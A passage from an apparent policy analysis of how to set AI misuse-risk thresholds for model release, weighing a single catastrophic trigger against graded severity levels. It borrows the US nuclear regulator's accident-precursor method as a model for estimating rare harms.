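In the example with safeguards A and B, level 3 attacks account for 30 of the 31.7 expected deaths a year when neither safeguard is in place. An analyst who modelled only those attacks would get the total nearly right and choose the better safeguard. For biological weapons, this is a good argument for modelling a single catastrophic event.

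But the 95% share depends on a yearly probability of 0.0003 that nobody can check. If the true probability were 100 times lower, level 3 would account for only about 15% of expected deaths, and most of the rest would come from level 2. Analysts need at least a rough estimate for the lower levels before they can know it is safe to ignore them. It is also less obvious that the worst attacks dominate in cybercrime, where moderate losses are common.

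The argument also assumes that expected harm is the right measure. A government with a separate limit on local poisonings would want to know about them even if a pandemic accounted for 95% of expected deaths.

### Scarce data and near misses

Critics can also say that nobody has enough data to estimate five probabilities when even one is mostly guesswork. Wisakanto and colleagues respond by estimating in wide bands, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000". Bands make it clear how little anyone knows, but they don't add any information.

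Data are scarcest for the worst level of harm, which a single-threshold model has to estimate anyway. Milder events happen often enough for analysts to count them, and some could have become much worse. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such events to study reactor accidents. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) traces the programme to a 1978 review that urged the NRC to analyse "precursors", meaning events that could be part of a chain leading to an accident. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 then made the work urgent.

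The method uses the plant's existing event trees and fault trees. Analysts mark the equipment that failed as failed, leave everything else at its usual probability, and calculate the chance that the event would have ended in damage to the reactor core. For example, the Catawba 2 reactor lost outside power during a storm in February 1996, and for almost two and a half hours one of its emergency generators couldn't supply the plant. The core was unharmed, but the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) puts the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, as "important" if it is at least one in 10,000, and as "significant" if it is at least one in 1,000.

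The first study went through about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these, analysts estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 430 years of operating a reactor. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to about once in 6,000 years. Precursors had become less serious but no rarer, so counting them would not have shown the improvement.

The same approach could work for misuse. Suppose that over five years a country records 200 cyberattacks on hospitals that reach only the office computers, each of which had a 0.001 chance of becoming a regional shutdown. Another ten attacks reach the systems that run the wards, and each of these had a 0.05 chance. The expected number of shutdowns is 200 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.7, or 0.14 a year. A yes-or-no record of regional shutdowns would probably contain no events.

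A regulator can also set a limit on near misses and check whether it is met. In 1999 the NRC's strategic plan included a goal of "no more than one event per year" that qualified as a significant precursor (NRC 1999). Inspectors can see within a year whether an industry has met such a goal, while checking a limit of one meltdown in 10,000 years would take far too long.

Misuse lacks much of what makes this work for reactors. Sattison writes that plants comply almost completely with the legal duty to report because inspectors work on site and the penalties are severe. Attackers report nothing, and victims often don't know whether an AI system was involved. Analysts also need a mature risk model to convert a near miss into a probability, and the 0.001 and 0.05 in the hospital example would currently be guesses. Even in the nuclear industry, it is inappropriate to read overall trends from the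 programme's reports because its methods and selection criteria have changed.

Missing one serious event can also distort the total. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the combined risk.

Attackers also learn from failure, so their next attempt may be more likely to succeed than the last near miss suggests. Milder events help in estimating the risk of severe ones only if they involve some of the same steps. We could learn a lot about the chance of an engineered pandemic from a single failed attempt to grow a pathogen, but very little from a thousand ransom attacks. Precursor analysis therefore looks promising for cyberattacks and much less so for biological attacks.

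### Gaming the lines

More severity levels also give a developer more thresholds to exploit. If a stricter rule starts at 40,000 deaths, a developer whose estimate is slightly higher has a reason to look for assumptions that bring it below 40,000. Grading lets a developer describe a partial failure as a success, for example by announcing that its safeguard "downgraded" an attack that still killed 20 people.

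A single threshold has the same weakness, and more depends on it. Safety buffers help somewhat, because a system that falls just below the threshold still counts as above it. Having someone other than the company do the classification also helps. In the NRC's programme, the regulator's analysts rate each event, a second analyst checks the work, and the plant gets 30 days to comment on any precursor before the rating becomes final.

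Separate frequency limits prevent most false claims of success. Safeguard B, for example, would fail a limit of 0.15 on the yearly probability of any harm, however much it reduced the worst attacks. It might pass a cap on expected harm alone, because downgrading attacks lowers expected harm even if small attacks remain. An organisation worried about such false claims should therefore set a limit for each severity level, even though these limits can reject a system with lower expected harm than one they accept.

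### Enforcing a single threshold

A regulator can enforce one threshold more easily than five. The company knows in advance what will stop a release, and a court has to settle only one factual dispute. A graded system cannot fully match these advantages, especially when officials have only days to decide. Caputo and colleagues also acknowledge that capability tests are relatively simple and avoid much of the uncertainty in estimating likelihood and severity.

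A single threshold still needs precise wording to be enforceable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same conclusion about a model. The phrase "significantly help" doesn't meet this standard, because reasonable readings of it gave opposite results for the same attacker.

Regulators could require companies to estimate the probability of each severity level, but make only one of those probabilities the legal trigger for blocking a release. The other estimates would guide the choice of safeguards and show whether the trigger was set at the right level. A single trigger seems better for a threat such as an engineered pandemic, where one outcome may dominate the risk and a mistake could be irreversible. For cybercrime, a single trigger would probably be either too high to affect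 most of the damage or so low that it blocked almost every capable model.
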